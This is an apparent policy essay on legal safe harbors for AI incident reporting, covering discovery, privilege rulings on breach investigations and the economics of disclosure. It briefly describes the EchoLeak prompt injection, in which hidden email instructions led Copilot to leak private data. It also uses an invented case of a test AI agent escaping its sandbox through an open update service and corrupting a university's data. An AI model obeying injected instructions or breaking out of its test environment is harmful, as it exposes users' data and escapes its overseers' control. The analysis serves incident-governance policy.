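# Safe harbors for good-faith incident reporting: why organisations withhold details and how law could change that

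## Incident reports and the argument for protecting those who file them

An incident report is a written account of a failure or near miss that the organisation responsible sends to someone outside it. Aviation, medicine and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting these reports, and lawmakers and companies are now trying to build them for artificial intelligence. The reports are meant to help other organisations avoid the same failures. But the organisation that knows most about a failure usually has the most to lose by describing it. Claimants can quote the report in court, regulators can use it to justify a fine, and competitors can show it to customers. A safe harbor is a legal rule that limits these consequences for organisations that report in good faith, which means honestly, promptly and completely, for the purpose of repair and prevention.

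*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This made incident reporting a pressing issue in AI. People disagree about whether developers should get legal protection in return.

### From a bare notice to a detailed report

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have caused harm. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions of an incident and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury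 or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also covers "near harm".

The broad definition suits a discussion of candour because it includes near misses. A near miss can have the same causes as an accident, so there is as much to learn from it, without anyone being hurt. It may also leave no trace outside the organisation. With no injured party to complain, outsiders will rarely hear of it unless the organisation discloses it.

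Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, in an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. The agent gets into a server at a university. The company could send out a notice saying that an agent reached an outside system during testing, that it took no data, and that the company has closed the access. That notice might be entirely true but useless to another developer running similar tests.

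Now suppose the company writes down the rest. The agent needed a software package that was missing from the test environment, and it looked for one through an update service that engineers had left open. Staff had muted the alarm for outgoing traffic eleven days earlier because it kept going off for no reason. The agent had tried the same route twice the month before. An engineer had warned a manager about it, and the manager had put off the fix until after a product launch. The company has since closed the route, restored the alarm with a narrower trigger and added a check that runs before every test. This is a detailed report because it gives the cause, the failed safeguard and the earlier warnings. It also describes the repair. Another developer could read it and inspect its own update service the same day. The university's lawyers would be at least as interested in the part about the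 manager.

Official formats already cover much of this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring a timeline, the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective actions. Investigators may need much more for incidents involving AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, records of recent changes, and the details of each tool the agent used.

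Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, as their test case. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories described what happened but left out the sensitive details that would explain how and why the assistant complied, so Ezell and colleagues could only list possible causes. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults probably need different repairs, but an outsider with only the advisories cannot tell which one occurred.

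A first report may lack detail because causes take time to find, rather than because the organisation is being evasive. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission treats reporting as a staged process, with modest questions about causes at the start and definitive answers in a final report. A sparse first report becomes a problem when no fuller account follows.

### Who needs to know what

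"Disclosure" can mean telling a government body, other organisations that run the same risk, or the public, and details that help one audience can be useless or harmful to another.

A government body has to judge how serious the event is, help contain it, and notice when several companies have the same problem. To do this, it needs the company's name and enough evidence to check the story, and it can keep both confidential. It need not be an enforcement agency. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub for AI. It suggested housing the hub at NIST, the US standards institute, because NIST does not enforce anything. The model was NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system on behalf of the aviation regulator.

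Other developers mostly need to know what failed, such as an open update service or a muted alarm, and how it was fixed. They have little need to know which company was involved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that agencies could share anonymised findings when other developers would benefit. Anonymising them may be difficult. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that rare combinations of details can identify the company behind a report, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

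The public, by contrast, wants to know which company had the incident, whether it affected them and whether somebody has dealt with it. People seldom need the logs, which may contain users' private messages or enough detail to repeat the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could attack a company with a duty to report just to force its confidential information out through the report. They suggest varying the detail by use, with different versions for public release, for reproducing the incident and for court. If that is workable, the law could protect a report without keeping the incident secret. A company could be required to notify the public promptly under its own name, with protection only for the fuller account that goes to the government and, without names, to the rest of the industry.

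It also matters whether reporting is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Voluntary sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. A specific event triggers incident reporting, which normally runs one way, from company to authority, because the law requires it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a complete legal duty specifies a body to report to, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Most of the provisions in that survey name the body but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

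Advocates of voluntary and mandatory reporting disagree about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better, and warns that an overly broad duty to report would obscure serious signals and discourage companies from sharing early ones. Its advice warrants some caution because its members are the companies such a duty would bind, but its worry about volume is fair. Others want to require reporting of every incident and near miss, whatever the severity. Their argument, as Sidhu and colleagues report it, is that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate.

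### Three things called a safe harbor

*Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2020) quotes Black's Law Dictionary, which defines a safe harbor as a provision that "affords protection from liability or penalty", and traces this legal meaning to the 1950s. Before then, American judges used the term to mean a place where ships could shelter. Congress rarely uses the label in section titles, and courts and agencies usually add it later.

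An everyday American example of a safe harbor is E-Verify, a government database that employers can search to confirm that a new worker may legally work in the country. An employer who checked it when hiring faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025). Employers don't break the law merely by not checking, and they can still rely on other proof, such as a green card.

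*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) argues that these rules can hurt those who fall outside them, because others start treating conduct outside the safe harbor as illegal. In 2004 the Texas education agency told school districts that their special education numbers would not raise an audit flag if those pupils made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. A safe harbor for incident reports could cause similar problems. If it covered reports filed within ten days, a court might come to treat an honest report filed on day twelve as a sign of bad faith, and companies might learn to write only what the conditions require.

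In AI policy, "safe harbor" refers to at least three arrangements. The relevant one here protects an organisation that reports its own incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an organisation that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

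Another arrangement protects outsiders who probe somebody else's system. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a later Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, drawn up by HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with such researchers. Participating companies promise not to take legal action over authorised research on their AI systems. Protecting researchers from being sued by the company they study does little for a company reporting its own failure, which has to worry about what nearly everyone else might do.

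Finally, some laws protect firms that follow a recognised security standard. Under the chapter of the Ohio Revised Code titled *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business that maintains a written security programme in reasonable conformity with a listed framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against tort claims (civil claims for harm) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. The operative section, *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), took effect in November of that year. None of its conditions concerns reporting, so a firm that meets them keeps its defence whether or not it explains how the breach happened. The law may therefore encourage firms to take care, but it gives them no reason to be candid about breaches.

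### The argument in five premises

The case for protecting organisations that report their own incidents comes down to five claims.

1. A detailed report raises its author's exposure, meaning the legal, regulatory, reputational and competitive losses the organisation risks.
2. That exposure is a main reason why organisations withhold detail.
3. Law can remove enough of the exposure to change what organisations do.
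4. Protected reports then arrive, and other organisations become safer by acting on them.
5. The gain in safety outweighs whatever protection costs in weaker deterrence and in lost redress for injured people.

The argument depends on all five claims. Someone could accept that candour is legally risky and still think that companies would stay quiet even if the law protected them, that nobody would read the reports, or that the drawbacks of protection would be too great.

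Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, makes the first two claims from experience. He expected companies to contribute their own incidents to the database, but eight years on they mostly have not. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) attributes this to liability, because the frank causal account that would make AI safer is also what a claimant's lawyer would most like to find. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disputes the first premise, arguing from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency lowers the exposure of responsible developers. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, since good records probably help a company that took care but not one like the company in the invented case, where an alarm was muted and an engineer overruled.

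The second premise also competes with an older explanation that hardly involves lawsuits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that an organisation that shares an incident bears the resulting harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone benefits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that no developer can trust its competitors to share in turn. If embarrassment in front of customers is the main deterrent, protection from lawsuits will not do much to encourage sharing, and confidentiality might do more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expresses roughly this hope, citing aviation's confidential systems as a way to make companies less hesitant. The third premise therefore depends on which kind of exposure keeps organisations quiet, since lawmakers have much more control over some kinds than others.

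*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that reporting systems "may be more effective" where reporters have a common interest in reporting, or where the system offers safe harbors or other incentives.

The fifth premise concerns people harmed by AI systems. They may need the company's own account to prove what went wrong, and the prospect of paying damages is one reason companies take care. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants to strengthen that incentive. To give developers of the most capable models a powerful reason to make them safe before release, its model bill would make those developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) and let people sue them directly. A safe harbor could weaken the incentive, and how much would depend on whether it protects only the report or also the conduct reported.

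### The rival view

The main alternative to a safe harbor is to require reports, send inspectors and penalise organisations that fail to report. On this view, the state does not need to offer legal protection in return for information it can demand. Governments do not reduce companies' liabilities in return for accurate accounts, and it is hard to see why they should do so for an AI developer that reports that its agent has broken into someone's server.

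On this view, the law should compel companies to report incidents because they are reluctant to do so. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that there is a major gap between what AI companies and governments know about the technology, and that mandatory reports of serious events which companies "might otherwise be reluctant to disclose" help to close it. An inspector with a right to see the logs may find the muted alarm even if the company is unwilling to incriminate itself by reporting it. If the penalty for hiding an incident is large enough, reporting it becomes the safer choice. Injured people also keep their evidence and developers keep their reasons to be careful, so nobody has to argue for the fifth premise.

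The poor record of existing reporting duties is weak evidence against this view, because its supporters can answer that nobody has tried a complete one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current regimes do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. In the case it examines most closely, California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation. A legislature could fill these gaps in the duty without conceding anything to the companies.

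The rival view also assumes that inspectors can discover incidents nobody reported and understand what they find, and that the penalty is large and likely enough to matter to some very rich companies.

A duty to report can be combined with protection for those who report. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which pair mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports and the removal of identifying details. A government could likewise require an AI developer to report and still limit what others may do with the report. Someone who accepts the duty then only has to decide whether those limits would bring in details that the duty, inspectors and fines would not obtain on their own.

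## How a detailed report becomes evidence against its author

Limiting what others may do with an incident report makes sense only if writing the report leaves its author worse off. The United States is a good place to check this, because its courts give claimants unusually wide access to a defendant's files. Suppose the invented AI company's agent, which got into a university's server, also corrupted two years of a laboratory's measurements. The company's engineers investigate and write everything down, including the muted alarm, the two earlier attempts and the manager who put off the fix. The university then sues for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

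### One report in a lawsuit

The university's lawyers can request the report without knowing that it exists. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand relevant documents to the other, they can ask for every document about the intrusion and send written questions that the company must answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021) that a party may obtain anything relevant to a claim or defence, provided that it is not privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. An account of what caused the intrusion is highly relevant. Marking it "confidential" does not exempt it, and the company risks penalties from the judge if it shreds the report once a lawsuit is likely.

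The university must also be able to show the report to a jury. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets the university use the company's own statements against it, including what employees wrote about their work while they held the job. If an engineer wrote that staff muted the alarm eleven days before the intrusion, the jury can take the sentence as proof that they did. The company may call the engineer to explain or offer evidence that the sentence is wrong, but it cannot have the sentence excluded as hearsay. A report by an outside investigator is somewhat harder to use because the university has to show that the investigator was speaking for the company.

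A sentence such as "we had seen this before" is more dangerous to a company in court than a description of the failure. A jury may accept that even a careful company could not have foreseen the failure, but that defence is very hard to make once the company's own report records two earlier instances and a warning that a manager set aside. Other developers would want to read the same passage because it shows that the fault recurs and that a warning may not be enough to get it fixed.

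Evidence that a company already knew of a danger can also increase the damages it has to pay. Most American states require something worse than carelessness before a jury may award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than repay a loss. A common test is whether the defendant consciously disregarded a known danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision, jurors saw evidence that Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel tank and that cheap repairs were available. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeal court upheld in 1981. Some states also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so the company would have to pay them itself.

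Most lawsuits settle before a jury hears the evidence, but both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster republished in January 2026, warns that documents without legal protection can make it harder to resolve lawsuits and regulatory proceedings on favourable terms.

So the first premise of the case for safe harbors, that a detailed report raises its author's exposure, holds for the company in this example, though it is less clear by how much. Without the report, the university could still prove its case from the logs, emails and witnesses, but its lawyers would have to find two brief events in months of logs and work out which employees to question. The report saves them that work by giving the dates and names, and it puts the case in the company's own words.

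### The rule on later repairs

American law already addresses a similar worry. A landlord who repairs a staircase after a tenant falls seems to concede that it was unsafe, and might leave it broken if the tenant could use the repair in court. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore stops claimants from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. Under this rule, the university could not use the company's new check before every test to prove that the company's earlier testing was careless.

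This rule helps the company only a little. It covers measures that would have made the harm less likely, and many federal courts hold that an investigation into the causes is not such a measure. It does not cover the earlier warnings, because they came before the harm. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) points out that the rule may also not cover measures that a report describes but the company never took. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the client makes three, the report is a record of six others that the client knew about and did not make.

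Even evidence of repairs is only partly protected. Claimants may use it for other purposes, such as to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also governs only what a jury may hear, so the university's lawyers can still obtain the document in discovery and follow its leads.

### Attempts to make the report privileged

To keep the whole report from claimants, a company needs a privilege, a right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings altogether, or something close to one. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for legal advice. It can extend to a specialist who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains tax records. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Claimants can sometimes overcome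 this protection by showing that they badly need the document and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

A report that engineers write to repair a test environment fits neither description. Companies that suffer data breaches have therefore tried to turn their investigations into legal work by having an outside law firm hire the investigators and receive their findings.

In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for this kind of emergency. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and all three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them. Customers sued and asked for the report. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*,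 ordered the bank to hand it over.

The judge accepted that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant began work. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without that prospect, and the new agreement described the same services as the old one. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a retainer that it classed as a "business critical" expense. About fifty employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant had received the report, which the judge took as further evidence that the bank needed it for business reasons. The bank objected that the ruling would push companies to keep no investigator on retainer or to hire an unfamiliar one after each breach. The judge answered that they could use different vendors, teams or scopes of work.

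The law firm Clark Hill claimed to have done something similar. Hackers had exposed confidential information about one of its clients, Guo Wengui, who sued. The firm argued that its usual security vendor had handled the business side of the response while a second company, Duff & Phelps, worked solely for its lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found no evidence that the usual vendor had ever produced findings about the cause. When Guo's lawyers asked in writing why the attack had happened, Clark Hill refused to answer, saying that its understanding came solely from its lawyers and their consultants, which contradicted its claim of a separate business investigation. The judge read the Duff & Phelps report, found pages of specific advice on improving security, and noted that Clark Hill had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. He concluded that the firm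 had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

Six months later, in July 2021, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania ruled against Rutter's, a convenience store chain that had hired the investigation firm Kroll after security alerts. The judge found that Rutter's did not anticipate a lawsuit when it hired Kroll (Morrison Foerster, 2021). On that reasoning, a company that hires investigators to find out whether anything went wrong will struggle to protect their findings from disclosure. Rutter's had to produce both Kroll's report and its communications with the firm, according to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* (2021).

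Companies have won a few of these disputes. The retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and disclosed the results. It ran another for its lawyers, and a court protected that one. Experian, a credit bureau, withheld its full report from its own incident response team, and the court counted this in its favour. McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection?* lists these cases among the few successes and describes a December 2023 ruling in which a court in Washington State refused to extend the earlier decisions to another company, McMenamins.

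The dispute has continued outside the United States. In 2025 the Federal Court of Australia decided *McClure v. Medibank*, a case against a health insurer. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* treats the case as a warning of how easily a company can lose privilege. But Debevoise, the firm that directed the Capital One investigation, maintains in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) that companies can still protect these reports despite the unfavourable rulings.

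Protecting a report this way is bad for safety. Under these rulings, a company has a stronger claim to protection if it withholds the report from the engineers who could act on it and leaves out advice on preventing the next breach.

### What the lawyers changed

To find out how these rules affect investigations, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators (specialists who reconstruct an attack from the traces it leaves), insurers and regulators. All 23 lawyers who took part said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer recalled getting a written report in about three quarters of cases before the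 Capital One ruling, and no written report in at least three quarters of cases afterwards.

When investigators did write something, lawyers edited it closely. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered two or three days of argument over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers especially disliked written recommendations, because a client might ignore some of them and then suffer another breach. Law firms gave the same advice in public. After the Clark Hill ruling, LexBlog, which collects lawyers' commentary, carried advice to leave remediation out of the report for counsel and to focus the document on helping counsel, "not improving data security". Hinshaw's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* urges companies to consider whether the vendor should write a report at all.

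Almost all of the lawyers also had their law firm sign the investigator's contract. Several preferred an investigator who had never worked for the client, because a court would more readily see the investigation as legal work. The new investigator then had to learn the network while the attackers might still be inside it. Some lawyers wanted a copy of every email between the investigator and the client. Technical staff would join a call, give the investigators the information they needed, and leave before the wider discussion. One investigator complained that volatile evidence could vanish while requests went back and forth through the lawyer.

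Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators disagreed for practical reasons. Nobody can usefully read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block, and the employee who hears the advice may leave before the company acts on it. An IT department also finds it harder to get funding for a repair without a written recommendation from an outside expert. Companies that avoid written reports for fear that claimants will use them can therefore lose information they need.

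The study also found that lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the client's security had been good. One lawyer said that some findings were too bad to put in writing. This fits the suggestion that records help careful companies and hurt careless ones, so the reports that do get written are a biased sample. They will tend to describe sound defences that failed and leave out lapses such as muted alarms.

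Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews show how the practice works better than they show how common it is. They recruited many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms, and the lawyers who depended most on insurers for business were the most likely to forbid a report. They also doubt the lawyers' reasoning, because most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, few of the lawsuits reach discovery, and privilege gives lawyers a reason to be in charge of work they may not understand. If part of the silence comes from habit and self-interest, a change in the law may not end it immediately.

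Companies also commission security assessments and simulated attacks before anything has gone wrong, and courts rarely treat the results as privileged. Most interviewees in the study thought that fear of discovery did not stop companies from commissioning this work, because preventing a breach was worth far more than the small chance of a document turning up in court. Lawyers did soften the wording and sometimes left an alarming assessment as a draft. Legal exposure seems to deter companies mainly after harm has happened, when a claimant is easy to imagine, which further complicates the case for protection.

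### Whether AI developers do the same

There is much less evidence about AI developers. McGregor reports that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm" or "incident". He advises companies to have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This is similar to what the breach lawyers do, but it is an informed observer's advice and does not show that any particular developer has told its staff not to write a report.

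Developers have growing reasons to be careful. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, about two thousand similar lawsuits that are still pending, and product liability claims against OpenAI. Courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product that can be defective.

The US government has made liability a larger part of its AI policy. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But the law has not settled whether the developer or the customer who deploys an AI agent must pay for the harm it does. A developer that writes frankly about its own part in an incident may strengthen the case that it should pay, since the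 customer has every reason to quote the account.

### Regulators, contracts and insurers

A company that gives a privileged report to a regulator may waive the privilege. American courts disagree about whether private claimants can then obtain the report, though Congress has removed this risk for certain cybersecurity reports. Showing a document to any third party can waive attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection may survive unless the recipient is an adversary.

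Regulators may also pass the report to one another. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, often asks for anything a company has given to another government body. A regulator confirmed that many lawyers believe sharing with one branch of government means sharing with all of them, and said this belief hindered agencies' work. This exposure is fairly well documented, because both a lawyer and a regulator described it.

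The regulators' experience gives some support to compelling disclosure instead. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, because clients had to deal with it on other matters. Many lawyers thought cooperating with the FTC was not worth it. A state insurance regulator could usually make companies talk by threatening their licences. Another regulator had almost stopped asking for reports, since in most cases nobody had written one. So an agency with enough power over a company can make it explain what happened, but if no report exists, the agency also needs the power to require the company to write one.

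Payment card contracts require a business that suffers a breach of card data to let a certified investigator investigate the breach and share the findings with the card companies. Other commercial partners commonly receive only short factual updates, often by telephone, because lawyers acknowledge that written updates would not be privileged.

Insurers almost never see a written report, even though they pay for the response and could use the findings to price risk and advise other clients. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides and would not let insurers keep copies or photograph them. Some lawyers feared losing privilege, although no court had ruled on whether sharing a report with a cyber insurer waives it. Others feared that the insurer would refuse the claim or raise the premium. Insurers mostly accept this because they would also have to pay if the report helped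 someone win a lawsuit against the client. One insurer tried discussing incidents only after it had paid the claim, when clients no longer had to fear a refusal. Clients were often still not forthcoming, perhaps because they were thinking about the renewal.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving AI agents. It also recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. Without some protection for the report, an insurer that followed the first recommendation would be asking its client to write the kind of document the client's lawyers least want to exist.

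### Investors, public records and rivals

Publicly traded companies face another risk, because investors and regulators can compare what a company told the public with what its employees wrote to one another. SolarWinds became the main test case after Russian hackers used its Orion software to get into government agencies and businesses. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC relied on internal messages and presentations in which employees described weak security while the company's website promised strong controls. It also alleged that the company's first announcement of the hack, in December 2020, misled investors by leaving out earlier attacks on customers.

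Business groups and security executives told the court that the lawsuit would discourage frank discussion inside companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claim about the announcement, but allowed the fraud claim over the website to continue. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Shareholders had already settled a separate lawsuit for $26 million.

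This outcome gives companies less to fear from an incomplete first notice than the SEC's complaint suggested. The surviving claim showed that candid internal writing can support a fraud case, but only because the public statement allegedly differed from it. A company can reduce that risk by correcting its website. It is plausible that the case made security staff write less, but this is still mostly an assertion by people who wanted the SEC to lose.

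Public-records requests worry companies because a journalist or competitor might obtain a report from the agency that received it. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by dropping the need to show substantial competitive harm. State laws vary, and lawmakers can exempt incident reports explicitly. The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed feared that information might leak once it left the company. That is some evidence of a general reluctance to share, but weak evidence that records requests in particular keep companies from sharing.

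The case for antitrust law as a deterrent to sharing incident details is weaker still. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured parties can recover three times their losses. Safety information is not automatically exempt. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to slow the technology down. But that suit objected to an alleged agreement to hold back, which is quite different from an AI developer telling its rivals about an open update service without disclosing its prices or launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A cautious company lawyer might still want that assurance in a statute, and the uncertainty could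 slow an exchange between a handful of close competitors. Antitrust law gives a developer much less reason to withhold an incident report from a government agency, which is not a competitor.

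## When silence costs less than reporting

A company deciding whether to report an incident has to weigh these risks against the risk that a journalist, an employee or the injured party will uncover it anyway. A company that cares only about money will stay silent if the chance of discovery, multiplied by what it would then lose, is less than the cost of reporting.

The following figures are invented, as is the company whose agent corrupted a university laboratory's measurements. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out. It would then pay a $10 million fine and $30 million in damages, and lose $20 million in business as customers left. A 20% chance of losing that $60 million total is an expected loss of $12 million.

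If the company reports, it pays the fine of 10 for certain. The university can then quote the company's own account, so it has a 50% chance of winning its 30, which adds an expected cost of 15. The company loses only 8 in business, because customers think better of a company that admitted a problem than of one that hid it. Reporting therefore costs 33 in total, nearly three times as much as silence.

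Few companies will do this calculation explicitly, and nobody knows the true figures. It is still useful because it shows which legal changes would affect the result.

### Others get most of the benefit

When a company weighs whether to report an incident, it leaves out the effects on everyone else. Another developer that reads the report can fix the same weakness in its own systems, but the company that reported gets none of the savings. The Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises the US Congress, described this problem in cybersecurity, where firms gained nothing by sharing information.

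Most of the 33 is also a transfer, since the fine goes to the state and the damages go to the university. A report costs society little to produce and may prevent several more incidents, but reporting costs the company 21 more than staying silent.

Companies might try to solve this by agreeing to share information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models such an agreement between two firms. Part of what each firm spends on security also helps the other, so each can spend less and still reach the level of security it would have chosen alone. Both are better off if they keep to the agreement. But each does better still by taking the other's information and holding back its own, so the agreement tends to fail unless something else rewards sharing. The model leaves out a more obvious reason for secrecy, which is that a firm may win customers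 when a rival suffers a breach.

The same model complicates the fourth premise of the case for safe harbors, that other organisations become safer by acting on protected reports. In it, firms that receive information spend less on their own security, and overall security can rise or fall. Some developers might use a rival's incident report mainly to save money.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result. In its model, sharing is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes, and more to large firms than to small ones. When one firm shares more, the other also has a reason to share more. Fierce competition between AI developers might therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems. But the result depends partly on shared information making customers more confident in the products, which is more plausible for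 companies selling security software than for a developer reporting how its agent gained access to someone else's server.

Gal-Or and Ghose also include the cost of leaks. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed information about a vulnerability to third parties, including the firm's potential competitors. Even after counting the benefits of sharing, Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that a government would have to offer stronger incentives than profit provides to achieve the best level of sharing for society.

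A company that reports incidents when its competitors don't can also look worse than they do. Suppose two developers each had three incidents last year, but only one reported them. A customer comparing the two would see three incidents at one and none at the other. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to report.

### Why customers do not assume the worst

Silence would be a poor strategy if customers took it as a sign of a bad record. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, explained why they might. Suppose four developers had zero, one, two and three serious incidents, and each can prove its number. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 1.5, so the developer with no incidents gains by disclosing its record. Customers then assume an average of 2 for the remaining three, so the developer with one incident discloses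 too. That raises the assumed average to 2.5, and the developer with two incidents follows. Customers can then infer that the last developer had three.

Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that disclosure be free, that companies can prove what they disclose, and that customers know when a company has something to disclose. If these conditions held for AI incidents, companies would gain nothing by hiding them, and there would be little need for a safe harbor.

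Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors, only companies with sufficiently good news disclose. Suppose each incident lowers a developer's value in customers' eyes by $10 million, and disclosure costs $6 million. The developer with two incidents would gain only $5 million by distinguishing itself from the one with three, so it stays quiet. Customers then know that a silent developer had two or three incidents, but not which. The problem is probably worse for incident reports than in this example, because the legal cost of disclosure rises with the seriousness of the incident.

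In 1985, Ronald Dye considered a different complication, that outsiders may not know whether managers have any information. A company with bad news can then hide among companies with no news. This seems to matter more for AI incidents than the cost of disclosure does, because a customer cannot tell whether a silent developer's agents behaved well, whether nobody checked the logs, or whether the lawyers advised against a report. The developer with a clean record, whose announcement starts the unravelling, can show that it knows of no incidents but can hardly prove that there were none.

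A regulator could remove some of this doubt by requiring every developer to regularly sign a statement listing the incidents it knows about. A company that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing. But a company that had never looked for incidents could still sign honestly.

### Changing the price of a report

The law can make reporting cheaper. Suppose a legislature cuts the fine from 10 to 2 for a company that reports its own incident. It also bars the university from using the report in court, which reduces the expected damages only to 6, because the university may still prove its case from other evidence. It keeps the report confidential too, which reduces the lost business to 4. Reporting now costs the company 12 in total, the same as silence.

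When reporting and silence both have an expected cost of $12 million, a company has little reason to report. The legislature therefore adds a $20 million penalty for any company that hides an incident which later comes out. A silent company now has a 20% chance of losing $80 million, an expected cost of $16 million, so reporting is cheaper at $12 million. The table gives each option's expected cost in millions of dollars.

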